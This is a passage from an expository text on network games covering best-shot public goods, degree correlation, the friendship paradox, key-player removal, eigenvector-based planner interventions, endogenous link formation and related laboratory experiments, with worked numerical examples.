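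Next, suppose each neighbour has degree 2 or 3 with equal probability. Agents with two neighbours cannot all provide, because the chance that neither neighbour provides would then be only 1/4, and each agent would prefer to stop. They cannot all stay idle, because nobody would provide and each would prefer to start. In equilibrium they provide with probability 3/4, and agents with three neighbours do not provide. A given neighbour therefore provides with probability 3/8. For an agent with two neighbours, the chance that neither provides is (5/8)² = 25/64, which is exactly the level at which the agent is indifferent and so willing to randomise.

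| Best-shot game, cost 25/64 | Neighbours have 1 or 2 links | Neighbours have 2 or 3 links |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with one neighbour provide with probability | 1 | – |
| Agents with two neighbours provide with probability | 0 | 3/4 |
| Agents with three neighbours provide with probability | – | 0 |
| A given neighbour provides with probability | 1/2 | 3/8 |

Agents with two neighbours thus go from never providing to usually providing, while each neighbour becomes less likely to provide. The neighbours provide less because they are better connected than before, and better connected agents free ride. Provision also falls in the population as a whole, from two thirds of all agents to 45 per cent under the example's beliefs.

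Galeotti and colleagues proved the general version for games of substitutes with two actions. When neighbours' degrees rise, the threshold rises or stays the same, but an agent at the new threshold expects less from each neighbour. Under complements, for any equilibrium in which actions rise with degree, there is a new equilibrium after the same change in which agents of every degree do at least as much as before and expect more from each neighbour.

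Both results concern the degrees of neighbours, and adding links to the population can make a neighbour less likely to have the highest degree. Suppose half the population has two links and half has ten, so that a given neighbour has ten with probability 5/6. If the agents with two links each gain six more, that probability falls to 5/9, because the agents with ten links now have a smaller share of all links.

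### Correlated degrees

In real networks, the number of neighbours a player has is often not independent of how many those neighbours have. Galeotti and colleagues cite evidence that well-connected scientists tend to write papers with other well-connected scientists, and that film actors show the same pattern. On the internet, well-connected routers tend to link to poorly connected ones.

When neighbours' degrees are correlated, an equilibrium is still guaranteed to exist in which actions rise with degree under complements if the correlation is positive, or fall with degree under substitutes if it is negative. In both cases the correlation reinforces the effect of degree, because a well-connected agent has more neighbours and each of them does more than a poorly connected agent's neighbours do.

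Other equilibria can exist alongside this one. If agents are linked only to others of the same degree, the agents of each degree play a separate game. This is the case in the example with groups of three and four, so the equilibrium in which only the smaller group joins is possible again.

If the correlation between neighbours' degrees has the wrong sign, there may be no equilibrium in which actions consistently rise or fall with degree. Galeotti and colleagues construct a game of complements in which agents with one neighbour are linked to very well-connected agents, while agents with two are linked to each other. A population of rings and ten-spoke stars has the same effect under the linear best reply. At δ = −0.2, an agent on a spoke chooses an action of 2, a member of a ring chooses 1.67 and the centre of a star chooses 5. The agent on the spoke does more than the ring member, despite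 having fewer links, because its one neighbour is so active.

Under substitutes, positive correlation can also reverse the prediction, so that an agent with more neighbours does more. At δ = 0.2, two agents who are linked only to each other do 0.83 each. An agent with two neighbours does 0.92 if those neighbours are so well connected that they do only 0.2 each. Since positive correlation is common in social networks, the prediction that well-connected people free ride has a weaker basis there than the prediction that they do more under complements.

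### Responding to the average

If agents respond to their neighbours' average action, an additional neighbour who does nothing matters because they lower the average. When degrees are independent, having more neighbours doesn't change the expected average, but it makes extreme averages less likely. The effect on behaviour depends on the curvature of the benefit.

In a game of complements, agents with more neighbours can be less active, even though neighbours' actions reinforce one another. Suppose joining costs 0.4 and brings a benefit equal to the square of the share of neighbours who join. Suppose also that each neighbour has one or two links with equal probability, and that only agents with one link join. An agent with one neighbour then faces a share of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its expected benefit is 0.5 and it joins. An agent with two neighbours faces a share of 0, 1/2 or 1,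 so its expected benefit is only 0.375 and it stays out. These choices match the assumed behaviour, so it is an equilibrium. If the benefit were the square root of the share, the expected benefit would be about 0.60 with two neighbours and still 0.5 with one. Galeotti and colleagues proved that having more neighbours encourages joining when the benefit curve flattens out and discourages it when the curve steepens.

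### Knowing more about the neighbours

People may know how many friends their friends have. In one of Galeotti and colleagues' examples, every agent has one or two neighbours and knows how many each neighbour has. An agent that acts loses 1 if no neighbour acts, gains 0.5 if one does and gains 2.25 if two do. In one equilibrium, pairs of agents linked only to each other act and everybody else stays idle, so agents with one neighbour sometimes act but agents with two never do. Each pair can coordinate because both members know that the other has no further links.

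Galeotti and colleagues proved that a weaker result still holds if an additional idle neighbour changes nothing and degrees are independent. Under complements, there is always at least one equilibrium in which an agent does more when it has more neighbours and when those neighbours have more neighbours. Under substitutes, there is always at least one in which an agent does less when it has more neighbours and when those neighbours have fewer neighbours. The line of five agents fits the pattern for substitutes. At δ = 0.3, the middle agent does 0.67 and the agents beside it do 0.55. If agents knew only their own degree and treated their neighbours' degrees as independent, all three would do 0.61.

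In *Games Under Network Uncertainty* (Chaudhuri, Sarangi and Tzavellas, 2023), agents know who their neighbours are and may be able to use this to infer more of the network. Actions are complements and best replies are linear. In one example, ten agents know that one of two networks has formed, and each can tell which one from its own neighbours. In the second network, one agent has all its neighbours from the first and more, yet at δ = −0.11 its action is lower, at 1.250 rather than 1.262. This doesn't conflict with the rule for nested neighbourhoods, because that rule compares two agents in the same network.

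Better-connected agents may also know less. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider networks with a core, whose members are linked to everybody, and a periphery, whose members are linked only to the core. A peripheral agent's neighbours are the core, so it can work out the whole network from its list of neighbours. A core member has the same list whatever the size of the core, so it cannot adjust its action to the actual network. Core members do more than they would with full knowledge if there are at least seven agents, all such networks are equally likely, and the core contains at most half of the agents.

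Actions again rise steadily with degree if all possible networks of n agents are equally likely. Agents then learn nothing about their neighbours' other links from knowing who their neighbours are, so each expects a neighbour to have n/2 neighbours. The equilibrium is given by the formula above with D = n/2. The prediction based on degree thus depends on agents' beliefs about the network as well as on how little of it they see. Kets (2008) showed in *Beliefs in Network Games* that two sets of initial beliefs lead to similar predictions only if they give similar probabilities to every event involving an agent and its neighbours.

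Agents who at first know only how many neighbours they have may also learn by watching them. In *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games*, Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez (2014) simulated the best-shot game on large random networks, with a tenth of the agents revising their choices in each round. When agents switched to their best replies, play reached equilibria of the game with full information about the network. These generally differed from the threshold equilibrium, but agents with few neighbours were still more likely to provide, because an agent stops as soon as one neighbour provides. When agents instead copied better-off neighbours, provision died out. A free rider next to a provider gets the same benefit without the cost, so providers copied free riders and never the reverse.

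*Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) found that, in games of complements, the equilibria under limited knowledge are not typical of the many that exist when agents know the network. One therefore needs evidence that people know little about the network before applying the threshold prediction to them.

### Neighbours have more neighbours

On average, people's friends have more friends than they do. The sociologist Scott Feld pointed out this "friendship paradox" in 1991. It arises because people with many friends appear on more lists of friends than people with few. Jackson (2017), in *The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms*, shows that a neighbour's expected degree in a random network is the average degree plus the ratio of the variance to the average. With the star's degrees, the average is 1.6 and the variance 1.44, so a neighbour has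 2.5 neighbours on average. In an Indian village that Jackson examined, the partners with whom households exchanged favours had over 40 per cent more links than the average household.

Jackson compared agents who respond to their neighbours with agents who have the same number of contacts but meet people drawn evenly from the population. For the second group, the average degree of 1.6 replaces D = 2.5 in the formula above.

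| Population with the star's degrees | Expected action of a contact | Agent with one contact | Agent with four contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (δ = −0.2), even draw | 1.47 | 1.29 | 2.18 |
| Complements (δ = −0.2), neighbours | 2.00 | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| Substitutes (δ = 0.2), even draw | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Substitutes (δ = 0.2), neighbours | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

The friendship paradox, that neighbours tend to be unusually well connected, raises the action at every degree in both games. Under complements, well-connected neighbours are unusually active, and everyone does more in response. Under substitutes, they provide unusually little, and everyone makes up part of the shortfall. Jackson proved this result for a broad class of games with complements. For substitutes, he worked it out in the best-shot game, where agents of every degree become more willing to provide even though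 each neighbour is less likely to.

The same bias can mislead people who care about the whole population but judge it by their friends. They overestimate how much others do under complements and how much others free ride under substitutes. Jackson suggests this is one reason students misjudge how much their peers drink. In a survey of more than 72,000 American students, over 70 per cent overestimated, by at least one drink, how much a typical student at their college drank the last time that student went to a party. But students may have understated their own drinking, which would also make their estimates of others look too high.

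Charness, Feri and colleagues (2026), in *The Friendship Paradox*, tested this misjudgement with 320 participants in networks of 20. The best action was halfway between the average of all the others' actions and a personal target that rose with degree. Everyone saw a map of the network, but some participants saw only their neighbours' previous actions while the rest saw everybody's. Those who saw only their neighbours' actions chose higher actions on average at every degree. They treated their neighbours' average as if it were the population's, although they could have used the map to correct for the difference and lost money by not doing so. The error persisted over thirty rounds, with half of the participants moved to another position for the middle ten. Because the experimenters set the targets to rise with degree, the results concern how people read a biased sample, not whether having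 more neighbours would itself have led them to do more.

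## Payoffs, new links and whom a planner should help

The centre of the star does more than the spokes under complements and less under substitutes, but whether it is better off depends on the externality. With the quadratic payoff, an agent at its best reply earns half the square of its action. With the benefit-and-cost payoff, every active agent reaches a total of exactly 1, so it earns b(1) minus the cost of its own action, where c is the cost of one unit. For the star with four spokes, at δ = −0.2 or 0.2, this gives:

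| Game | Externality | Centre earns | Each spoke earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint effort (complements) | Positive | 2.30 | 1.02 |
| Local public good (substitutes) | Positive | b(1) − 0.24c | b(1) − 0.95c |
| Status race (complements) | Negative | b(1) − 2.14c | b(1) − 1.43c |
| Output competition (substitutes) | Negative | 0.03 | 0.45 |

With positive externalities, the centre earns more than the spokes in both kinds of game. In the joint effort it works harder than they do, while in the local public good it gets the same benefit as they do at a quarter of the cost. With negative externalities, it earns less than the spokes in both games.

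### When better connected players earn more

When agents know the whole network, better-connected agents do not always earn more. At δ = 1, the centre of a star may be the only provider, and it then earns less than any spoke. In *Network Games*, Galeotti and colleagues proved a more dependable advantage for players who know only their own degree. If externalities are positive and an additional idle neighbour does not affect a player's payoff, expected payoff never falls as degree rises. Under complements, this holds in every symmetric equilibrium in which actions rise with degree, provided neighbours' degrees are independent or positively correlated. Under substitutes, it holds in every symmetric equilibrium in which actions fall with degree, provided neighbours' degrees are independent or negatively correlated.

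The proof uses the fact that a player with five neighbours can always imitate a player with four by choosing the same action. If the fifth neighbour does nothing, the two players can expect the same payoff, and if it does something, the player with five gains. The best reply must be at least as good as this imitation. The conditions on correlation ensure that the other four neighbours do at least as much, on average, as the neighbours of a player with four. With negative externalities, the player with fewer neighbours can imitate the one with more, so payoffs never rise with degree.

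In the large population with the star's degrees, players with four neighbours earn 3.38 from the joint effort at δ = −0.2, while players with one neighbour earn 0.98. In the best-shot game with a cost of 1/4, players with one neighbour provide the good and are left with 3/4 after the cost. Players with four neighbours provide nothing and have access to the good with probability 15/16.

Players with more neighbours can earn less if either condition fails. If players respond to their neighbours' average action, an additional idle neighbour changes the payoff. In the earlier example where the benefit of joining was the square of the share of neighbours who join, players with one neighbour joined and expected to gain 0.1, while players with two stayed out and got nothing. The population of rings and ten-spoke stars violates the condition on correlation. With joint effort at δ = −0.2, a spoke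 there earns 2, while a ring member, who has twice as many neighbours, earns only 1.39.

### What a new link does

These results compare agents within one network. A new link changes the network, and agents other than the two it joins may respond. Suppose two spokes of the star become neighbours.

| Action | Complements, before | Complements, after | Substitutes, before | Substitutes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
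| Centre | 2.14 | 2.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Each newly linked spoke | 1.43 | 1.83 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Each other spoke | 1.43 | 1.46 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Total | 7.86 | 8.90 | 4.05 | 3.75 |

With strategic complements, no agent does less after a new link is added, as Bramoullé and Kranton note in *Games Played on Networks*. If actions have a ceiling, the link affects a distant agent only when a chain of agents below the ceiling connects that agent to the link.

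Under substitutes, a new link can lead an individual agent to do more or less. Here the two newly linked spokes do less because each now benefits from the other. The centre does more to make up for part of their cuts, and the remaining spokes respond by doing slightly less.

A new link has a more predictable effect on the total. It cannot raise the largest equilibrium total when each agent's action is weighted by what that agent would do alone. Bramoullé and Kranton derive this from the potential function, which equals half the weighted total in equilibrium and peaks at the equilibrium where that total is largest. A new link between i and j subtracts δx_i x_j from the function, so the function is no higher for any list of actions and its peak cannot rise.

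The new link raises total payoff in some games and lowers it in others. In the joint effort, total payoff rises from 6.38 to 8.17. In the status race, all five agents spend more and reach the same b(1) as before, so all of them lose. Under output competition, total profit falls from 1.84 to 1.54. In the local public good, the group saves 0.30c and everyone still has access to 1 unit, although the centre now pays slightly more.

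In the local public good game, a new link cannot lower total payoff if all agents are alike, everyone is active before the link, and there is only one equilibrium both before and after. Each agent had access to exactly 1 unit of the good before the link and has access to at least 1 unit after it, while total provision has not risen. When agents are alike, a new link can therefore reduce total payoff only if some agents are already free riding completely or there are several equilibria.

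### Linking two stars

Galeotti and colleagues give an example in which a new link is harmful. Twelve agents form two separate stars, each with a centre and five spokes. They play the best-shot game, in which access to the good is worth 1 and providing it costs c. Everyone has access in equilibrium, so the total payoff is 12 minus c times the number of providers, or 12 − 2c if the two centres provide.

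Suppose the centre of the first star becomes a neighbour of one of the second star's spokes. That spoke now has two providers, and nobody has a reason to change. If the two centres become neighbours instead, they can no longer both provide, because each would rather rely on the other. If one stops, its five spokes lose their only provider and must each provide, so the total payoff is 12 − 6c. In the other outcome, neither centre provides and all ten spokes do, so the total is 12 − 10c.

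A full list of the equilibria puts the harm in perspective:

| Providers | No link | First centre linked to a spoke of the second star | Centres linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both centres | 12 − 2c | 12 − 2c | No equilibrium |
| First centre and spokes of the second star | 12 − 6c | 12 − 5c | 12 − 6c |
| Second centre and spokes of the first star | 12 − 6c | 12 − 6c | 12 − 6c |
| All ten spokes | 12 − 10c | 12 − 10c | 12 − 10c |

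A link between the centres removes the best equilibrium and leaves the other three unchanged, so it does harm only if both centres were providing. With continuous actions at δ = 1, provision by both centres is as fragile as provision by the centre of a single star, and once all ten spokes provide instead, a link between the idle centres has no effect. The example therefore applies best where habit or an agreement has kept the well-connected agents providing. Linking a centre to a spoke of the other star can save money, because in one equilibrium that spoke stops providing.

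Linking the centres raises provision from two units to six or ten. This is consistent with the result about totals, which concerns only the largest equilibrium total, and that total is ten with or without the link.

In *Public goods in networks*, Bramoullé and Kranton concluded that welfare can be higher when there are holes in a network, because a new link gives agents access to more of the good but weakens their incentive to provide it. The example leaves out the gain from access because a second provider adds no benefit in the best-shot game. The gain appears if the benefit is 2c√y, the function used earlier for local public goods. When both centres provide, total payoff is 22c. A link from one centre to a spoke of the other star raises it to 22.8c, because that spoke now has access to two units. A link between the centres lowers it to 20.9c or 18.9c, even though the idle centres then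 have access to five or six units.

When players know only their own degree, more links can still make some of them worse off. In the earlier best-shot example with a cost of 25/64, each neighbour becomes less likely to provide after links are added, and the expected payoff of a player with two links falls from 0.75 to 0.61. The average payoff still rises slightly, from 0.656 to 0.668, because players now have more links.

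Galeotti and colleagues proved a more favourable result for games with complements and positive externalities. Suppose that degrees rise both among neighbours and in the population as a whole, and that neighbours' degrees are not negatively correlated. Then for every old equilibrium in which actions rise with degree, there is a new one in which the average player's expected payoff is at least as high. But players might not end up in that equilibrium.

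### Removing the key player

A planner may want to reduce activity, for instance in a network of criminals, by removing one person. Ballester and colleagues call the person whose removal lowers total activity the most the key player. In a game of complements, removing an agent eliminates its own activity and also the activity it encouraged in others. Their measure of the combined loss, which they call intercentrality, is

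b_i² / m_ii,

where b_i is the agent's Katz–Bonacich centrality and m_ii is the part of it that comes from walks ending where they began, including the walk of length zero.

The formula counts every walk that passes through agent i, with longer walks weighted less. Each such walk is a walk that ends at i followed by one that starts at i, and squaring b_i counts all these combinations. A walk that visits i several times can be split at any of the visits, so the square counts it once for each visit. Dividing by m_ii corrects for this.

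In the star with four spokes at δ = −0.2, total activity is 7.86. Without the centre, each spoke does 1, so the total falls by 3.86 to 4. Removing a spoke lowers it by only 1.95. The centre, which is the most active agent, is therefore also the key player.

These need not be the same agent. Ballester and colleagues consider two groups of five, each fully linked internally, and an eleventh player who connects the groups by linking to two members of each. Those four members have five links each, one more than the eleventh player, and are the most active players at both strengths of complementarity below.

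| | δ = −0.1 | δ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action of the bridging player | 1.75 | 8.33 |
| Action of a group member linked to the bridging player | 1.88 | 9.17 |
| Loss from removing the bridging player | 2.92 | 41.67 |
| Loss from removing a group member linked to the bridging player | 3.28 | 40.33 |

At δ = −0.2, long walks between the groups account for much of the activity. All of these walks pass through the bridging player, who is now the key player despite being less active.

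A planner who can remove two players can do poorly by removing the best target first and then the best target among those who remain. At δ = −0.2, this means removing the bridging player and then a group member, which reduces total activity from 91.7 to 35. Removing one well-connected member from each group would reduce it to 24.4.

The same formula works under substitutes if the walks have negative weights and everyone remains active. In the star at δ = 0.2, the centre is the agent whose removal lowers total activity most under complements. Under substitutes, removing it lowers the total by only 0.05, because the centre was doing little and the spokes do more once it leaves, whereas removing a spoke lowers the total by 0.87.

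### Changing incentives

A planner can change what agents would do on their own, for instance by subsidising or taxing their activity, instead of removing them. In *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, Galeotti and colleagues assume that the cost is the sum of the squared changes, so large changes for a single agent are expensive. The planner has a fixed budget and wants to maximise total payoff in the resulting equilibrium.

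Their method breaks any set of changes down into patterns given by the eigenvectors of the network matrix. If the changes follow an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, equilibrium actions change in the same pattern, multiplied by 1/(1 + δλ). The star has two patterns in which the centre and the spokes both change:

| Change for the centre and the four spokes | Eigenvalue | Multiplier at δ = −0.2 | Multiplier at δ = 0.2 |
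|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| (2, −1, −1, −1, −1) | −2 | 0.71 | 1.67 |

The multipliers follow the same logic as the small disturbances considered earlier. Changes reinforce one another when they push neighbours in the same direction under complements, and in opposite directions under substitutes.

With the quadratic payoff, total payoff is half the sum of squared actions, so the planner does best by changing incentives in the pattern with the largest multiplier. Galeotti and colleagues proved that, as the budget grows, the best intervention approaches the network's eigenvector with the highest eigenvalue under complements and the one with the lowest under substitutes. With a small budget, the best intervention also depends on agents' initial incentives.

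For the star under complements, the planner should help everyone, and help the centre twice as much as each spoke. A budget of 8 allows an increase of 2 for the centre and 1 for each spoke. At δ = −0.2, this raises total payoff from 6.4 to 34.2, and no other use of the budget could give a total even 0.1 per cent higher. Equal increases for all five would give 32.7, and spending everything on the centre would give 24.0.

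Under substitutes, the planner should push the centre and the spokes in opposite directions. The eigenvector doesn't show which side to help, because reversing its signs gives another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. If each of the five agents would choose action 1 in isolation, the spokes are already more active than the centre at δ = 0.2. The best small intervention widens this gap, lowering the centre's incentive by about 0.58 for every unit it adds to each spoke's. When firms compete in output, this means taxing the firm that competes with everyone and subsidising the four that compete only with it.

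The theorem allows negative actions, however, and ruling them out changes the advice for the star even at small budgets. The centre's initial action is only 0.24, so a planner with a budget of 0.25 can raise the four spokes' incentives enough for the centre to stop on its own, and discouraging it directly then adds nothing. With a budget of 8, supporting the four spokes equally raises total payoff from 1.8 to 11.7, while using the whole budget on the centre would raise it to only 6.7.

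Whom a planner should help also depends on the planner's goal. Under complements, a planner who wants the highest total activity, rather than the highest total payoff, should give support in proportion to Katz–Bonacich centrality. At δ = −0.2, the centre should then get one and a half times as much as a spoke instead of twice as much. By the same calculation at δ = 0.2, a planner with a small budget who wants the highest total activity should give the centre a quarter of what each spoke gets, whereas a planner who wants the highest total payoff would discourage the centre.

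With a large budget, the advice to follow the lowest eigenvalue applies to competing firms but not to local public goods, where agents free ride. In the version that Galeotti and colleagues study, the cost of providing the good rises increasingly steeply, and total payoff falls as the sum of squared actions rises. A planner with enough money therefore gives all agents what they need, so that nobody has to provide anything.

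How large the budget must be depends on the network. Under complements, when two groups have few links between them, encouraging both is only slightly more effective than encouraging one and discouraging the other. The two highest eigenvalues are then close together, and agents' initial incentives still matter even with a fairly large budget. Under substitutes, the gap between the two lowest eigenvalues matters instead. Galeotti and colleagues compare two networks that look almost the same. In the first, which is two-sided, these eigenvalues are −3 and −1.64, so one way to divide the agents is clearly best. In the second, they are −2.62 and −2.30, and two different divisions are almost equally good.

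Ceilings can also stop help from spreading. Bramoullé and Kranton add a ceiling of 6 to the earlier example of two groups of four with a single link between them. The two connecting agents then reach the ceiling, and the others do 5 each. A small subsidy to one of the others no longer raises activity in the opposite group, because the connecting agents cannot do more.

All these calculations require the planner to know the network, which is difficult when it is very large. In *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions*, Neuman and Tuschmann (2025) studied a planner who instead uses a graphon, a function that gives the strength of interaction between any two members of an infinite population. Agents act over time, and the planner can keep adjusting their incentives. They proved that there is a single best intervention for the infinite population, and that it is close to the best one for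 a large finite network that the graphon describes well. When payoffs are quadratic, the problem again separates into patterns given by eigenvalues, and within each pattern the best intervention scales the existing differences between agents.

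## When people choose their own links

In the stable equilibrium of a fixed star at δ = 1, the four spokes provide and the centre free rides on them. The spokes cannot drop their links to the centre. In many settings, though, people choose whom to ask for advice or whose work to follow, and they have little reason to choose someone who provides nothing. When players choose their links, the centre of the star can be the only one who provides.

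### Paying for a link

In *The Law of the Few* (working paper 2008, journal article 2010), Galeotti and Goyal let players choose both how much of a local public good to provide and whom to link to. Their main example is information. Surveys had long found that most people learn about products or election candidates from a small minority of opinion leaders, who otherwise differ little from everyone else. In a study of 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, only 20 per cent were opinion leaders. Galeotti and Goyal asked whether this pattern could arise among players who start out identical.

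Player i's payoff is the one for perfect substitutes, less the cost of links:

π_i = b(x_i + sum of neighbours' provision) − c × x_i − k × (number of links i pays for).

A player can pay k to link to another without that player's consent, and each then has access to what the other provides. As before, units are chosen so that a player alone would provide 1. If k is greater than c, no link is worth its cost, so everybody provides 1.

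Let k be less than c, and suppose that one player provides 1. Everyone else can get that unit for k instead of producing it for c, so they all link to the provider and provide nothing. The provider gets nothing from these new neighbours, so it has to go on providing 1. The resulting network is a star with the provider at its centre.

The opposite star, with four providing spokes and an idle centre, is an equilibrium in the fixed network but not when players choose their links. No spoke would pay for a link to a player who provides nothing. The centre might pay for some of the links itself, but even then any spoke could stop providing, pay for a link to another spoke and save c − k.

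### Why only a few provide

A player who pays k for a link must save at least that much on its own provision, so the neighbour must provide at least k/c. Galeotti and Goyal concentrate on strict equilibria, in which every player would lose by changing any of its own choices, so each link saves more than it costs. If a link to one provider is worth paying for, the other providers would want one too, so all the providers are linked to each other. Each provider therefore has access to all provision, and since a provider always has access to exactly 1, total provision is 1.

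Because the providers' shares add up to 1 and each share is larger than k/c, there must be fewer than c/k providers, however many players there are. At k = 0.4c, for example, there can be only one or two. Everyone else links to all the providers and provides nothing. When k is more than half of c, only one provider is possible and the network is a star.

Providers sometimes spend less than the players who link to them. In a star with k = 0.4c, the centre spends c and each spoke spends 0.4c. If two players instead provide half each, everyone else pays for links to both and spends 0.8c. The provider who pays for the link between the two spends 0.9c, but the other spends 0.5c, less than anybody else.

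Other equilibria have more provision, but they depend on players being exactly indifferent between two choices. For example, if k is exactly half of c, four players can form two separate pairs in which each player provides a half. A player could then pay for one more link and stop providing without gaining or losing anything.

A small deviation can still upset a strict equilibrium. In a fixed star where the centre provides, a small cut by the centre grows until it provides nothing. If the spokes pay for the links and k = 0.6c, however, they would drop them once the centre provided less than 0.6. The former centre would then have to provide 1 again or pay for a link to somebody else, so it could free ride only briefly on spokes that pay for the links.

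### Who ends up in the centre

If the players are identical, any of them can be the centre. Galeotti and Goyal proved that a small difference in cost determines which one is. If one player can provide the good slightly more cheaply than the rest and k is below c, that player is the centre of a star in every strict equilibrium, and the others provide almost nothing. The cheaper player wants slightly more of the good than anybody else does, and no other arrangement can give it that amount while leaving every player content with its links.

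In this game, the central player has many neighbours because it provides, whereas in a fixed network a player's position determines how much it provides. Someone who saw only the finished network would find the best-connected player doing the most, which is the usual pattern under complements in a fixed network, even though the actions here are perfect substitutes. To infer the kind of game from this pattern, one has to know how the links formed.

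The star whose centre provides the good is also the most efficient equilibrium, because it needs the fewest links. The centre still provides too little, because it ignores the benefit to the spokes. In one of Galeotti and Goyal's examples, each agent's benefit from y units is log(1 + y), and a unit costs 1/2. The centre of a five-agent star then provides 1 unit, although 9 would be best for the group.

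The centre can become a free rider again if information travels further than one link. Suppose it passes along any chain of links without loss, so that knowing someone with a well-informed friend is as good as knowing the friend. Suppose also that one player has the lowest cost of acquiring information and a different player has the lowest cost of being linked to. In the only strict equilibrium, the player who is least costly to reach forms a link to the one who acquires the information, and everybody else links to this go-between, whom Galeotti and Goyal call a connector. The connector has the most neighbours but acquires no information, while the player who acquires it has only one neighbour.

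### Links of varying strength

When players differ by more than a trivial amount, as real ones do, allowing only full links or none can have odd effects. Kinateder and Merlino (2022), in *Local Public Goods with Weighted Link Formation*, let players choose links of any strength between 0 and 1. A link of strength one half costs half of k and gives access to half of what the neighbour provides. The players also value the good differently, so some would provide more than others if alone.

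One of their examples has seven players, with c = 1 and k = 0.3:

| Player | Would provide alone | Provides in equilibrium | Links to players 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.35 each | Full link between them |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.80 | 0.10 each | Full links to both |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0 | Strengths 0.97 and 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0 | Strength 0.35 to one of them |

A full link to player 1 costs 0.3 and brings 0.35 units, so a unit obtained through the link costs about 0.86 instead of 1. A player who wants more of the good therefore strengthens its links to players 1 and 2 first, and starts providing the good itself only when both links are at full strength. Players 3, 4 and 5 have reached that point, but players 6 and 7 have not. Because units are cheaper through links, players 6 and 7 use more of the good than they would alone.

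Kinateder and Merlino proved that this pattern holds generally if k is low enough for links to form and players strengthen a link whenever doing so does not lower their payoff. The largest providers form a core in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Anyone outside the core who provides something has a full-strength link to every core member. Only the players who would provide the most on their own can be in the core, because core members have access to everything that anyone provides, and a player who wanted less would stop providing. Players who want more of the good never provide less than players who want less of it.

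This ranking can fail if only full links are available, as Kinateder and Merlino found in *Public Goods in Endogenous Networks* (2017). In the example, player 7 wants so little of the good that a full link would not be worthwhile, so it would provide 0.09 itself. Player 6 values the good much more, so it would link to both core players and provide nothing.

### Do people form the star?

Van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram (2014), in *Competition for Status Creates Superstars*, tested the theory with 320 participants in Amsterdam, who played 75 periods in fixed groups of four or eight. In each period, participants chose how many whole units to provide and whom to link to. A unit cost 55 points and a link cost 70, and only the player who paid for a link benefited from it. The first unit a player had access to was worth 92 points, the second 60 and the third 25, so a player alone would provide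 two. When the game is played for a single period, the only kind of equilibrium is one where one player provides two units and the others link to that player.

Nobody wants to be the centre of this star, because the centre earns 42 points, exactly what it would earn with no links, while each spoke earns 82. Van Leeuwen and colleagues therefore varied the reward players received for each incoming link, setting it at 0, 22 or 66 points. A player's choices in a period cannot change how many others link to that player in the same period, so the reward leaves the single-period equilibria unchanged, although it does change which position is more attractive.

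| Group size | Reward per incoming link | Groups forming a star, last 25 periods | Average units provided by the centre of a star | Average earnings without the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 9% | 1.83 | 33.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 11% | 1.82 | 38.9 |
| 4 | 22 | 86% | 2.22 | 60.9 |
| 8 | 22 | 73% | 3.49 | 81.6 |
| 4 | 66 | 53% | 3.61 | 59.7 |
| 8 | 66 | 86% | 7.07 | 67.9 |

Without rewards, stars were rare and did not become more common with experience. Usually two or three players provided two units each. Participants earned less than the 42 points they could have had by ignoring each other, whereas the predicted star would have given them an average of 72 in the small groups and 77 in the large ones. Van Leeuwen and colleagues note a similar failure in an experiment by Rong and Houser, where players chose only whether to provide, not how much. In the basic version of that experiment, groups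 formed an equilibrium network about 13 per cent of the time.

The centre gives up because it loses only a little by stopping for one period and may hope that somebody else will take over. It can then pay for a link and earn 82. Everyone can reason this way, and the single-period theory doesn't determine who should go first.

### What keeps the centre providing

A reward of 22 points raises the centre's earnings in a group of four from 42 to 108, which is more than a spoke earns. With larger rewards or larger groups, the position becomes valuable enough for others to compete for it, and the centre has to provide more than two units to keep it.

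The competition should end when no spoke can gain by providing more than the centre. In a group of eight with a reward of 66 points per link, if the centre provides seven units, a spoke could challenge it by providing eight. That would cost 440 points, but the spoke would gain 396 points from the links of the six other spokes and save the 70 points it now spends on its own link, leaving it 26 points better off. If the centre already provides eight units, a challenger needs nine, which cost 495 points, more than the same gain of 466. Van Leeuwen and colleagues therefore predicted eight units in this treatment, and four in the two treatments with an intermediate incentive to compete. In the published version of *Competition for Status Creates Superstars* (2020), they call this kind of outcome challenge-free.

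Both the averages in the table and the course of play were close to these predictions. In the large groups with the high reward, the second-highest provider averaged four units over the first 25 periods and later gave up. In the treatments where the prediction was above two units, stars at the predicted level formed 319 times before the last ten periods, and the centre then cut its provision only 12 times. Centres that did so gained in the next period but lost about seven times as much over the periods that followed.

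Competition can push provision above the efficient level, which was four units in every treatment. Large groups with the high reward provided nearly twice that amount and, excluding the rewards, earned less than large groups with the low reward.

A centre who receives rewards might also provide more out of fairness or gratitude. To check this, van Leeuwen and colleagues had other groups play with the same high rewards but imposed the links that earlier groups had chosen. These centres had the same income from links, but nobody could take the links away, and only a handful of them provided more than two units.

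*Superstars Need Social Benefits* (van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram, 2013) reports an earlier, separate experiment with 156 participants over 50 rounds, and its results point the same way. As in Galeotti and Goyal's main model, links benefited both players. When players were rewarded for incoming links, 11 of 14 groups settled on a stable network, compared with 3 of 13 groups without the reward. Four of the groups settled on a star whose centre provided more than the single-round equilibrium requires. In three of those four, the centre cut back to two units or fewer in the last round, when there was no longer a position to defend.

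In both experiments, the rewards were money from the experimenters. Outside the laboratory, they might be advertising income or the reputation a programmer gains when others use their code. Where people get no such reward for being linked to, the evidence gives little reason to expect a lasting star.

### Differences between players

Players in the 2013 experiment also had slightly different costs, between 22 and 29 points per unit. Because players could choose only whole units, these differences were in theory too small to determine who became the centre. Yet in 10 of the 11 groups that settled on a star with rewards, the centre was the player with the lowest cost. This fits Galeotti and Goyal's idea that a trivial advantage can decide who provides, but the lowest-cost player was always labelled A, and the label alone may have helped the groups to coordinate. The cost differences were also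 not enough by themselves, since most groups without rewards never settled.

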